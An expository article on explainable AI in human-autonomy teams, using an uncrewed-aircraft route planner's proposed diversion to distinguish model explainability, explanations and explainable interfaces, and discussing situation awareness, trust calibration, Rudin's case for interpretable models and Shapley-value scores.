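# Model explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces in human-autonomy teams

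## What an operator needs to know about an autonomous teammate

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more partly independent machines that depend on each other to finish a shared task. Such teams work in cockpits, control rooms, vehicles and hospitals. The machine perceives its surroundings, plans, and sometimes acts without instruction. The operator, who supervises, directs or works with the machine, has to follow its behaviour closely enough to use it well and catch its mistakes.

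Engineers can make the machine's model (the programmed or learned function that turns its inputs into a decision) easier to understand, produce explanations of particular decisions, and build an interface that delivers those explanations to the operator during the work. People often confuse these three kinds of help. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) arranges them as layers, with the model at the bottom and the interface on top. What each layer should contain depends on what the operator needs to know.

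An operator might supervise several uncrewed aircraft from a ground station while software plans a route for each one. Partway through the mission, the software proposes diverting one aircraft because radar has picked up an unidentified contact near its planned route and a small storm is drifting across that route. The operator can accept the diversion, reject it or draw another route, while still monitoring the other aircraft.

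### Tool, automation or teammate

The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and pursue a common goal. On that view, a machine can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and found no consistent definition, though most definitions include a common goal and mutual dependence.

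A moving map is a tool. Operators have to look at it to get anything from it, and they make every decision themselves. An autopilot that holds a heading is fixed automation, which acts by itself but only within limits that somebody set beforehand. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare using an autopilot to choosing a floor in a lift, and then imagine the same pilot flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but the drone's choices will depend on circumstances that nobody fixed in advance, so the pilot has to rely on it to choose well.

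Lyons and colleagues draw five requirements for a human-autonomy team from this contrast. The machine must have some authority to decide on its own actions. It must communicate, and its communication must make its intent clear to the person. The person and machine must share an understanding of the task, the division of labour and each other's strengths and weaknesses. Each must also depend on the other's work.

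The route planner is close to the border between tool and teammate. It would be a tool if it drew a path only on request, but it monitors the airspace continuously and chooses when to propose a change. An operator managing several aircraft relies on it to do this, and it depends on the operator for approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into assistance to the human (Level 1), human-AI teaming (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3) (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Teaming*). Level 1 includes help with choosing actions, so a planner that only recommends would arguably stay there, while one that divides the work with the operator would be Level 2.

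Researchers also dispute whether a machine can be a teammate. The National Academies committee holds that the word implies neither humanness nor any loss of human control. *Human-AI teams* treats it as an open problem whether AI systems can ever count as actual team members, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate. Operators need information in either case, because they depend on the machine's judgement.

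### Situation awareness, mental models and trust

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call much of what an operator needs to know situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the diversion case, the operator perceives the aircraft, the contact and the storm on the map, understands that the contact's course crosses the aircraft's path, and anticipates that the two will come too close in a few minutes if nobody acts.

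The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Researchers can measure situation awareness objectively by asking operators about the state of the world and comparing their answers with the true state. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. Operators may therefore think they understand a situation when they don't, and a designer who only asks them whether a display helped will not find out.

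The planner's current task, its goals, the information it has received and the limits of its abilities all affect what will happen to the aircraft, so the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate them along with the rest of the situation.

Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, while a mental model, a person's understanding of how a machine works and when it fails, lasts longer. Over several months, an operator might learn that the planner stays well clear of storms and reacts late to slow-moving contacts. This knowledge is part of the operator's mental model, whereas knowing that the planner is currently steering one aircraft around a storm is situation awareness. Endsley describes how a mental model supports awareness by directing attention to the information that matters and supplying the means of combining it into a forecast. A false mental model can therefore impair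 awareness even when the display is perfect. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that the planner takes fuel into account will not look at the fuel gauge before accepting a detour. Endsley also cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and then resist correction.

Operators rely on trust when they don't know enough about a system to predict what it will do. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a thermostat in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. If the thermostat shows the room temperature, the setting and whether the furnace is running, the householder can predict its behaviour from the display alone. If it has only an on-off switch, using it depends on beliefs about what goes on inside. They then tested the idea in an experiment very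 similar to the diversion case, with 120 participants each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each participant steered five simulated uncrewed aircraft around hazards and each other while picking out hostile targets. One version of the software highlighted a conflict and left the rerouting to the participant. Another asked permission to reroute without showing the conflict. A third highlighted the conflict and asked permission to reroute.

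Lyons and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, report that participants complied twice as often when they could see the planner's reason for rerouting. People who trusted the automation more also complied more, but only when the reason was not shown. This fits the thermostat account, since people who saw the reason had a better basis than trust for deciding.

Higher compliance is not necessarily better, though. The conflict detector in the experiment raised false alerts 10 per cent of the time, so a participant who accepted every proposal would also have accepted needless diversions. A doubled acceptance rate does not by itself show whether the additional acceptances were correct. Human factors researchers aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's real ability in the conditions at hand. This leads to appropriate reliance, in which the operator follows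 the machine when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, object to the common habit of justifying explanations by the trust they create, and ask for calibration instead. Too much trust leads to complacency, as Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues observe, and too little can increase the operator's workload by adding the job of checking the machine.

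### Out of the loop

Suppose the planner has proposed forty diversions this month and all forty were sensible. Then its weather feed freezes, and the forty-first proposal routes an aircraft around a storm's old position and toward its new one. The operator first has to notice that the weather picture has not changed for ten minutes, which is hard with several aircraft on the screen and a planner that is usually right. Then, while the aircraft keeps flying, the operator has to find out whether the fault lies in the feed, the planner or the data link.

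People who monitor an automated system are often slow to notice that they need to step in, and they then need more time to work out what state the system is in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley traces the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the drop in mental engagement when a person goes from doing a task to watching it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the same change from active controller to passive supervisor. Because the system very rarely fails, the supervisor seldom has to intervene, but each intervention is critical.

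Endsley cites a review by Gawron that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. *Human control of AI systems* gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447 as examples in which operators could neither identify the cause of the failure nor work out how to resolve it. These records show how supervision can fail, but they don't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because they leave out the accidents that automation prevented. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that automation is recognised in aviation as good for safety.

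Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments on automation that took over different shares of a task. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises their finding that, as automation took over more, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness got worse, as did people's performance when they had to take back control. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Endsley's version, the automation conundrum, adds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

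Operators do not seem to correct for this by themselves. Endsley cites a study by Nordhoff and colleagues in which 46 per cent of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45 per cent reported that they had become more complacent. These are self-reports, and both can be true of the same driver at different moments, since a driver who steers less can look around more. Endsley interprets the results to mean that awareness becomes more variable and that people cannot tell when theirs is low.

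### Why learned models make it harder

Older automation follows rules that people wrote. It can still confuse its users, and pilots have long experienced "automation surprises", in which a flight system behaves unexpectedly in rare conditions. But an engineer can look up the rule behind each surprise, and an instructor can teach it.

With a learned model there may be no such rule. Suppose the planner's developers trained it on many simulated and recorded flights, and nobody specified how close a contact must come before the planner diverts an aircraft. Any threshold emerged from the training and may shift with altitude, fuel or time of day. Endsley notes that even the developers of such systems often do not know which features of a situation drive the output. The operator has to build a mental model from experience, which comes mostly from ordinary days.

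Learned behaviour can also look strange without being wrong. Lyons and colleagues describe software agents trained by trial and error to play video games. One, playing Pac-Man, passed up nearby food to move closer to a hostile ghost. Others, flying spaceships in a cooperative game, learned to spin as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at a ship's centre. The spinning made no sense to an onlooker but did not hinder a human partner. Similarly, an operator who sees the planner choose an odd-looking route cannot tell from its oddness alone whether the route is clever or faulty.

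A learned system can change without any visible sign, leaving the operator's mental model out of date. Some systems keep adjusting while in use, and others change only when the supplier installs a retrained version. For example, an operator may have correctly learned that the planner overestimates the danger from weather, and so routinely reject its detours. If a new version corrects this but looks the same on the screen, the operator may keep rejecting detours that are now necessary. Endsley's remedies include refresher training and tests with human users before each new version goes into service.

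### Five questions about one diversion

When the planner proposes its diversion, the operator might reasonably ask five questions. The answers below are invented, but a real system would have to provide answers like them.

| The operator's question | A useful answer | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | It proposes the southern route for this aircraft and is waiting for approval. | A report of the planner's current state and output |
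| Why? | The contact's course crosses the planned path, and the storm blocks the shorter way round. | An account of what actually produced the proposal |
| What will it do next? | It will return the aircraft to the original route once past the storm. | The planner's intended future steps |
| How sure is it? | The contact's heading is uncertain, and the weather data are six minutes old. | Estimates of confidence that somebody has checked against outcomes |
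| What if the weather clears? | It would still divert, because of the contact, but by the shorter way. | A fresh run of the planner on a changed situation |

Sanneman and Shah match questions like these to the levels of situation awareness. Perception covers what a system is doing, and understanding covers why. Anticipation covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case and what would have to change for a different outcome. Their definitions do not mention confidence. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues summarise a scheme by Jessie Chen and colleagues that places uncertainty beside the forecast of success or failure. Uncertainty matters just as much for trust, since an operator can only match trust to the machine's ability with some indication of how often it is right in conditions like the current ones.

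An explanation of why a system proposes an action may not show what it would propose if conditions changed. Suppose a planner proposes a diversion, and the system scores each input's influence on that proposal, giving the radar contact 60 per cent and the weather 40. The scores partly explain the proposal, but they do not show whether the planner would still divert if the weather cleared, because the radar contact might or might not be enough to trigger the diversion by itself. Finding out would require running the planner again without the storm.

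The questions also differ in how long the operator can wait for an answer. Endsley warns that people making real-time decisions often cannot stop to study an explanation, and argues that in fast-changing situations they gain more from display transparency, a continuous view of the machine's current actions, planned actions and uncertainty. With the contact closing, the operator needs to see the proposed route and its uncertainties at a glance, with enough of the reason to spot a mistake. The question about the weather clearing can often wait until the aircraft is safe, and answering it in the debriefing may do more good because the answer can correct the operator's mental model before the next flight.

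## Three concepts and how they come apart

Finding out whether the planner would still divert in clear weather requires being able to run it again on a changed situation. Someone then has to turn the result into words or a picture the operator can use, and the workstation has to present it when the operator has time to look. These are three separate jobs, and their usual names go back to a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense.

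### DARPA's model and interface

In August 2016 DARPA invited proposals for work on explainable artificial intelligence. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the difficulty of explaining AI systems to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation. Later learned systems worked much better but were harder to explain. DARPA set three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the explanation interface, and understanding the psychological requirements for an effective explanation.

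DARPA wanted the same teams to develop both the model and the interface, because it expected breakthroughs to come from the right combination of machine learning and interface design. Gunning and Aha (2019) count eleven such teams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology, reviewing theories of explanation and advising the programme's evaluator on what to measure. Gunning and Aha write that attempts to make early AI systems explainable had fallen short of what users needed, partly because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

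One of the two test areas resembled the diversion case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, describes an operator who directs autonomous systems through a series of missions. The machine learns to fly simulated missions and explains its behaviour in a review afterwards. The operator then decides which tasks to delegate in future. Explaining behaviour in a later review is easier than explaining a diversion while the contact is approaching.

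Charles River Analytics, one of the eleven, shows how a team might carry out the plan. Its software examined how a learned system represented concepts that people use, then added and removed those concepts to see how the output changed. It used the results to build a causal model of the system, turned the model into a narrative, and presented the narrative through an interactive interface.

DARPA's diagram has boxes for the explainable model and the explanation interface but none for the explanation, so it is hard to say where that narrative belongs. The call describes interface techniques as the means to "generate effective explanations", which puts the explanation on the interface side. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, instead interprets the programme as having one stage that generates explanations and another that presents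 them.

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, credit DARPA with formalising the distinction between model and interface, and later work mostly starts from DARPA's version. They also point to an earlier design, from 2006, in which Core and colleagues kept reasoning, logging and interaction in separate modules.

### A layer for the explanation

Kong and colleagues treat the explanation as a separate layer between the model and the interface. Their bottom layer, model explainability, includes models that people can follow directly and methods that explain a finished model. Researchers who develop AI algorithms work on this layer and judge it by how complex the model is and by how accurate, complete, robust and efficient the resulting explanations are.

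In the middle layer, data scientists turn computed results into a graph, an image, text or speech, considering how people reason. In the top layer, designers, developers and cognitive scientists who know the field adapt the presentation to a particular task. In the diversion example, the researchers might find that the contact influenced the planner more than the storm did. The data scientists would express that as a sentence or a coloured line, and the designers would decide whether to put it on the main map.

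Towards the top layer, Kong and colleagues would test the people rather than the model. They would check whether operators understand the system, trust it to the right degree and find it satisfactory, and then whether the team finishes its task faster and with fewer errors. They rank the team's results above the operators' satisfaction, since people can like a system that does not help them. They name no measures for the middle layer.

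The literature still conflates the terms. A widely used survey by Arrieta and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), associates explainability with "explanation as an interface between humans and a decision maker", which combines all three concepts in one definition.

### Four questions for each concept

It helps to ask what each concept is a property of, who makes it, when it exists and how it fails.

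| | Model explainability | Explanation | Explainable interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it a property of? | The model, relative to the people and methods that examine it | Nothing on its own: it is an account of some decision for some recipient | The operator's workstation |
| Who makes it? | The engineers who choose and train the model | A program, the machine itself or another person | Designers, developers and cognitive scientists |
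| When does it exist? | As long as that version of the model does | Once somebody or something produces it, before, during or after the event | Throughout the mission, even with nothing to explain |
| How does it fail? | Nobody can follow the model, even with tools | It is false, or the recipient cannot make sense of it | It delivers the account too late, or where nobody looks |

The column on explanations draws mostly on two attempts at a formal definition. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines a system as explainable when some means can produce an explanation of a given aspect of it for a given group of people. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert, so a manual written by engineers would count.

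*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four other definitions and adds a distinction between the circumstances of an event and those of its explanation. In its example, a man tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine, gets nothing and gives up. He later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still being cleaned. A second system has explained the first, after the event and in another setting. Likewise, software that does not fly the aircraft could explain a diversion to the operator in the debriefing.

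### Different kinds of thing

The following notation, sketched for the diversion example, makes the difference in kind easier to see. It is not taken from any of the works above.

- Model: *M*(*x*) = *a*
- Explainer: *E*(*M*, *x*) = *e*
- Interface: *I*(*e*, *s*, *o*) = (*d*, *t*)

The model *M* takes the inputs *x*, such as radar, weather and fuel, and returns an action *a*, here the southern route. The explainer *E* takes the model and the same inputs and returns an explanation *e* of why the model returned that route. The interface *I* takes the explanation, the situation *s* and the operator's state *o* (busy with another aircraft, say) and returns what to display, *d*, and when, *t*.

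Model explainability, which has no symbol in these lines, is how well people can follow *M*, either directly or with the help of some *E*. An explanation is a single value of *e*. The explainable interface is the function *I*, running on the operator's equipment. A supplier asked for "an explainable planner" could therefore deliver a simpler planner, a text generator or a new screen, and claim in each case to have filled the order.

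*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer notation that splits the explainer into two parts. An extractor takes evidence from the model, its inputs and its output, and an interpretation function gives that evidence a meaning. For example, the contact's score of 60 per cent is evidence. "The planner diverted because of the contact" is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even if the score was calculated correctly. This split helps engineers trace a misleading account to either the evidence or its interpretation.

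### Taking the diversion apart

Model explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces do not guarantee one another, so a buyer has to check for each separately. The diversion example shows this for each pair.

A route planner might consist of twelve written rules, one of which diverts any aircraft that would otherwise pass within five kilometres of an unidentified contact. Any engineer could read the rules and predict the next proposal. But suppose the ground station shows only a new route and Accept and Reject buttons. The model would be highly explainable, yet the operator would receive no explanation and have no interface that could deliver one. Bohlender and Köhl make the related point that the theoretical existence of an explanation does not make a system explainable, because the people concerned need access to it.

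In another version of this case, a large neural network that nobody can read replaces the rules. An engineer at the supplier's office runs it again without the storm, then without the contact, and finds that the contact alone is enough to trigger the diversion. The engineer phones the ground station to report this. The operator now has a correct explanation of an unreadable model without using an explainable interface.

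An account can also be fluent but unconnected to the model. Suppose a text generator receives the map and the proposed route but has no access to the planner. It writes that the aircraft is turning south to keep clear of the contact, but the planner chose that turn because of a faulty fuel reading. The generator would write the same sentence for any planner that chose this route, so *e* depends on *a* and not on *M*.

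Bohlender and Köhl distinguish a faithful explanation from a made-up story by whether it carries the relevant information about the thing it explains. A street map carries information about a city's roads because the map would be different if the roads were different. The generated sentence fails this test because it would stay the same if the planner's reasons changed. DARPA listed story generation among the techniques worth pursuing, as a way to "rationalize" plausible explanations of any opaque system. Such stories can be true, and developers can check them against the model, but the way they are generated doesn't ensure that they are true.

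A good display can present a wrong explanation. Suppose the supplier installs a retrained planner, but the explainer still works from the old version. The new planner diverts an aircraft because of the contact, and the display attributes the diversion to the storm. The explanation appears promptly, in plain words, next to the aircraft it concerns. When the storm moves off, an operator who believes it will probably cancel the diversion and send the aircraft back towards the contact. A clumsier display might have done less harm, because fewer operators would have read it. Labarta and colleagues want explanation systems to record which model version, data and configuration produced each explanation, which would let an investigator find this fault afterwards. Preventing it requires checking that the planner and explainer versions match before an explanation is displayed.

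Conversely, the right information can exist but not reach the user. Bohlender and Köhl describe a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and straight back on at the next junction because a traffic message reported an accident. The message log contains the reason, but only an engineer could find it there, whereas a symbol marking the accident site would be enough for most drivers. The driver needs the reason in a different form, and it is not obvious whether form belongs to the explanation or the interface. Kong and colleagues place the choice between text, image and speech in the explanation layer. The earlier layered framework in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni et al., 2018) makes format part of interface design, its middle layer. The line between explanation and interface is therefore a convention, and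 a project has to decide early who chooses the form.

### Are the layers really stacked?

An interface may help its user even when nobody has explained the model, although Kong and colleagues' description of the interface as building on the other two layers suggests otherwise. In an example from Leue and colleagues, an emergency driver approaching a junction that is hard to see from a distance asks the traffic management system for the fastest safe way through. The system draws a route on the vehicle's navigation display and adds live pictures of the junction. The pictures don't show how the system chose the route, but they let the driver check it against the road. The example is invented and nobody has measured its effect, but comparing a recommendation with the road is an ordinary way to check it.

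The same approach would work at the ground station. A map showing the contact's track, the storm and the age of the weather data lets the operator judge a diversion without an explanation of the planner. It can also reveal a fault that an accurate explanation would not. When the weather feed froze and the planner steered around the storm's old position, an accurate explanation would have been that the planner was avoiding a storm, but the age of the data would have exposed the fault.

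If an explanation is an account of why the machine did or proposes something, an interface can be useful with no explanation in it. Leue and colleagues define an explanation more broadly, as information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, for a given goal. Live pictures of a junction arguably meet this definition, so a defender of the stack could call them explanations. But weather maps and fuel gauges would then be explanations too, and the word would no longer distinguish information that depends on the machine's reasons from information that doesn't.

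An interface can also show a model's output directly, without an explainer, as when it displays the planner's next five waypoints. Cappuccio and colleagues quote a definition by Chromik and Butz that allows an explanation interface to draw on either the machine-learning model itself or explanation-generating algorithms.

The interface also affects the design of the system beneath it. Labarta and colleagues propose an architecture that keeps the three concepts independent, with separate services for the model, the explanations and the interface. Fixed contracts between the services let engineers replace one without rebuilding the others, and different interfaces for developers, auditors and domain experts can share the same explanation service. But they also argue that once users can interact with explanations, interface design and system architecture become inseparable, because the system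 must be able to respond to every new action the interface allows.

A button marked "What if the weather clears?" works only if the planner can run on an edited situation and return a result quickly. Labarta and colleagues report that a delay longer than about one second interrupts a person's train of thought, and explanation methods differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they need. A designer can build an interface without an explainable model, but the model and explainer limit what the interface can offer. The stack describes fairly well how an explanation reaches the operator, but there are also paths to the operator that bypass the middle layer.

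### Where accuracy belongs

The bottom layer has a second problem. Kong and colleagues judge it partly by the accuracy, completeness, robustness and efficiency of the explanations it produces, and these are not properties of the model. Two explainers connected to the same planner may attribute the same plan to different causes, one correctly to the contact and the other wrongly to the storm. Accuracy depends on how well an explanation matches the model, so it is a property of the explanation.

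They seem to have placed accuracy in the bottom layer for practical reasons. They note that tests of this kind need no end users, and that algorithm researchers can run them alongside measures of the model itself, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. The bottom layer therefore groups work by who does it and how, which helps with planning a project. It is less useful for finding a fault, because a poor score could mean either that the planner is too complex or that somebody chose a bad explainer. Moving accuracy up a layer would fix this and give the middle layer the measures it lacks.

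Rizzo and colleagues would resist this separation. They hold that a model is only as explainable as its explanations are effective for users, and they reject a hard division between models that are interpretable in themselves and models that need explaining afterwards. DARPA comes close to this view when it suggests that a well-designed interface could make existing models more explainable. The view is partly right, since a model that baffles every user is not explainable in any sense the users care about. But it implies that wording an explanation more clearly makes a planner more explainable even if the planner is unchanged, so a regulator comparing two planners could not tell whether the planners differed or only the wording of their explanations. Bohlender and Köhl's definition keeps what is right in this view with less confusion. It makes explainability relative to a group and a means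 of explaining, but treats it as an ability, which a system can have before anyone uses it.

By contrast, Leue and colleagues' final definition requires an explanation to be provably correct information that measurably helps a person understand. Under that definition, neither the text generator's sentence about keeping clear of the contact nor the outdated explainer's account was an explanation. Correctness and measurable benefit are sensible requirements for engineers, but making them part of the definition leaves the operator without a word for what is on the screen, since a false account looks like a true one until somebody checks.

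Counting only true accounts as explanations also works badly for learned planners. Leue and colleagues assume that engineers can deduce explanations from provably correct models of the system, though they concede that models of its surroundings will always simplify. Engineers usually have no separate, provably correct description of how a network trained on recorded flights decides, so hardly any account of its behaviour would qualify as an explanation. It is more useful to let explanations be true or false and to test them. The supplier can check an account against the planner's behaviour by running the planner again without operators, but has to show the account to operators to learn whether it helps them.

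## Model explainability: what can be understood about the model itself

A supplier that calls its route planner explainable might mean that a person can work out its proposals by hand, that each of its parts stands for something familiar, or that engineers know how its training arrives at a result. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates these senses because researchers kept calling models interpretable without specifying what they meant.

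### Three senses of understanding a model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A planner with twelve written rules is simulatable, but one with a long enough list of rules is not. Lipton therefore argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. He also notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path through it for a single case. A balanced tree with 4,096 end points needs only twelve yes/no tests to reach any of them. An operator could check how such a tree reached one decision to divert, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind and predict its general behavior.

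A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, such as "contact closer than five kilometres". Even then, a parameter's meaning can depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link flu vaccination to higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A planner's weight for storms could shift in the same way when an engineer adds fuel as an input.

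Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning has no such guarantee, so a retrained planner may score as well as the old one on average and still behave differently in particular situations.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, follows Lipton's three headings but describes algorithmic transparency as openness of the calculation from input to output, which is a property of the finished model. Arrieta and colleagues' survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't support this. Under them, a planner that adds up four numbers, each produced by undocumented preprocessing,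 would be simulatable but not decomposable, because anyone could do the sum on paper without learning what the planner takes into account.

### Readable models and explainers added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can follow without a separate explainer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines it as a model whose designers restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field. They might limit it to a handful of rules, since people can handle only about seven items at once. They might also require that, all else being equal, a planner never becomes less likely to divert when a contact is closer. This would leave most of the planner unreadable but would rule out one kind of unexpected behavior, so Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum.

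Neural networks can fall on this spectrum too. Rudin describes image classifiers by Chen, Li and colleagues that learn typical parts of each category from the training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new picture, the network measures how closely parts of the picture resemble the stored ones and adds up the weighted similarities. The user sees the same matches the network used.

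A post-hoc explainer explains a finished model without changing it. It might generate text, point to similar past cases, or fit a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one decision. Gunning and Aha list this last approach, which they call model induction, among DARPA's three strategies. The others are interpretable models and "deep explanation", which changes a network so that it learns more explainable features. Lipton points out that post-hoc methods have the advantage that engineers can apply them to an opaque model without reducing its performance.

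### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks this attraction has led people astray wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Her argument has four premises.

1. An explainer that imitates a black box cannot match it everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function and nobody would need the black box. An explainer that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. It can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.
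2. An accurate explanation can leave out what the user needs. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same.
3. People who make high-stakes decisions have to combine the model's output with facts it lacks, and have to catch its errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Adding an explainer leaves two models to troubleshoot.
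4. For many such decisions, an interpretable model is just as accurate.

She concludes that regulators might ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The premise about imitation applies to fewer explanations than it seems to. If an engineer reruns the planner without the storm and reports that the route stayed the same, the report is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the planner. Rudin also doubts this kind of explanation, because the smallest change that reverses a decision differs from case to case, and a user who knows it still doesn't know how much weight to give a fact that the model never received. Those are good reasons to want more than one rerun, but they don't make the rerun's result wrong.

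The main objection to transparent models is that they may perform worse. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension because the best-performing methods are often the least explainable, and their chart of it has neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. Lipton warns that building doctors' trust with transparent models might get in the way of improving health care. If an opaque planner avoided more collisions than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one so that the operator could understand it better would mean losing more aircraft.

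Rudin answers that the chart contains no data and its axes have no units, and she offers counterexamples based on data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, interpretable models did no worse. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably.

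The three rules came from an algorithm that searches for the rule list *f* with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. At λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the training cases. A buyer could ask a planner's supplier to repeat the search for several values of λ and report how accuracy changes, which would replace the notional chart with a measured one. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and effort to build. She also doubts that companies will build them voluntarily, since they can charge for a secret formula more easily than for three published rules.

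She gives a reason to expect success elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and she calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a conjecture about typical data.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debts and previous arrests. A planner that works from raw radar returns has no such columns. Lipton cites his own work on medical records, where linear models approached the performance of neural networks only after heavy hand-engineering of the inputs, which made the models' parts harder to interpret. Image classifiers that match parts of birds suggest that interpretable models can close the accuracy gap on raw data, but they don't show that the same holds for airspace. Rudin's proposed ban applies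 only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To find out whether one exists for a route planner, the supplier has to build both kinds of model and compare them on the same flights.

### One set of scores, three planners

Many post-hoc explainers score each input's contribution to an output, often using Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised these in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In an explainer, the inputs are treated as the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's current output and its output in a baseline situation.

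Take any set *S* of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the inputs in *S* keep their present values and all the others take their baseline values. With *n* inputs in total, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ *k*(*S*) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)), where *k*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. Each term measures how much adding input *i* to *S* changes the output. The weights *k*(*S*) make the total an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

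Suppose a planner has two yes/no inputs, a radar contact and a storm. Both are present, so both equal 1, and the baseline is 0 for both, meaning an empty sky. The output runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the planner recommends diverting. With two inputs, both weights are ½, and the contact's score is

φ(contact) = ½ × (*v*(contact) − *v*(neither)) + ½ × (*v*(both) − *v*(storm))

Three planners could combine the two hazard inputs differently. One recommends diverting only if both hazards are present (AND), one averages the inputs, and one recommends diverting if either hazard is present (OR).

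| Planner | Neither hazard | Storm only | Contact only (the weather clears) | Both (now) | Contact's score | Storm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For AND, the contact's score is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. For the average, it is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and for OR, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5. The storm's scores are the same by symmetry.

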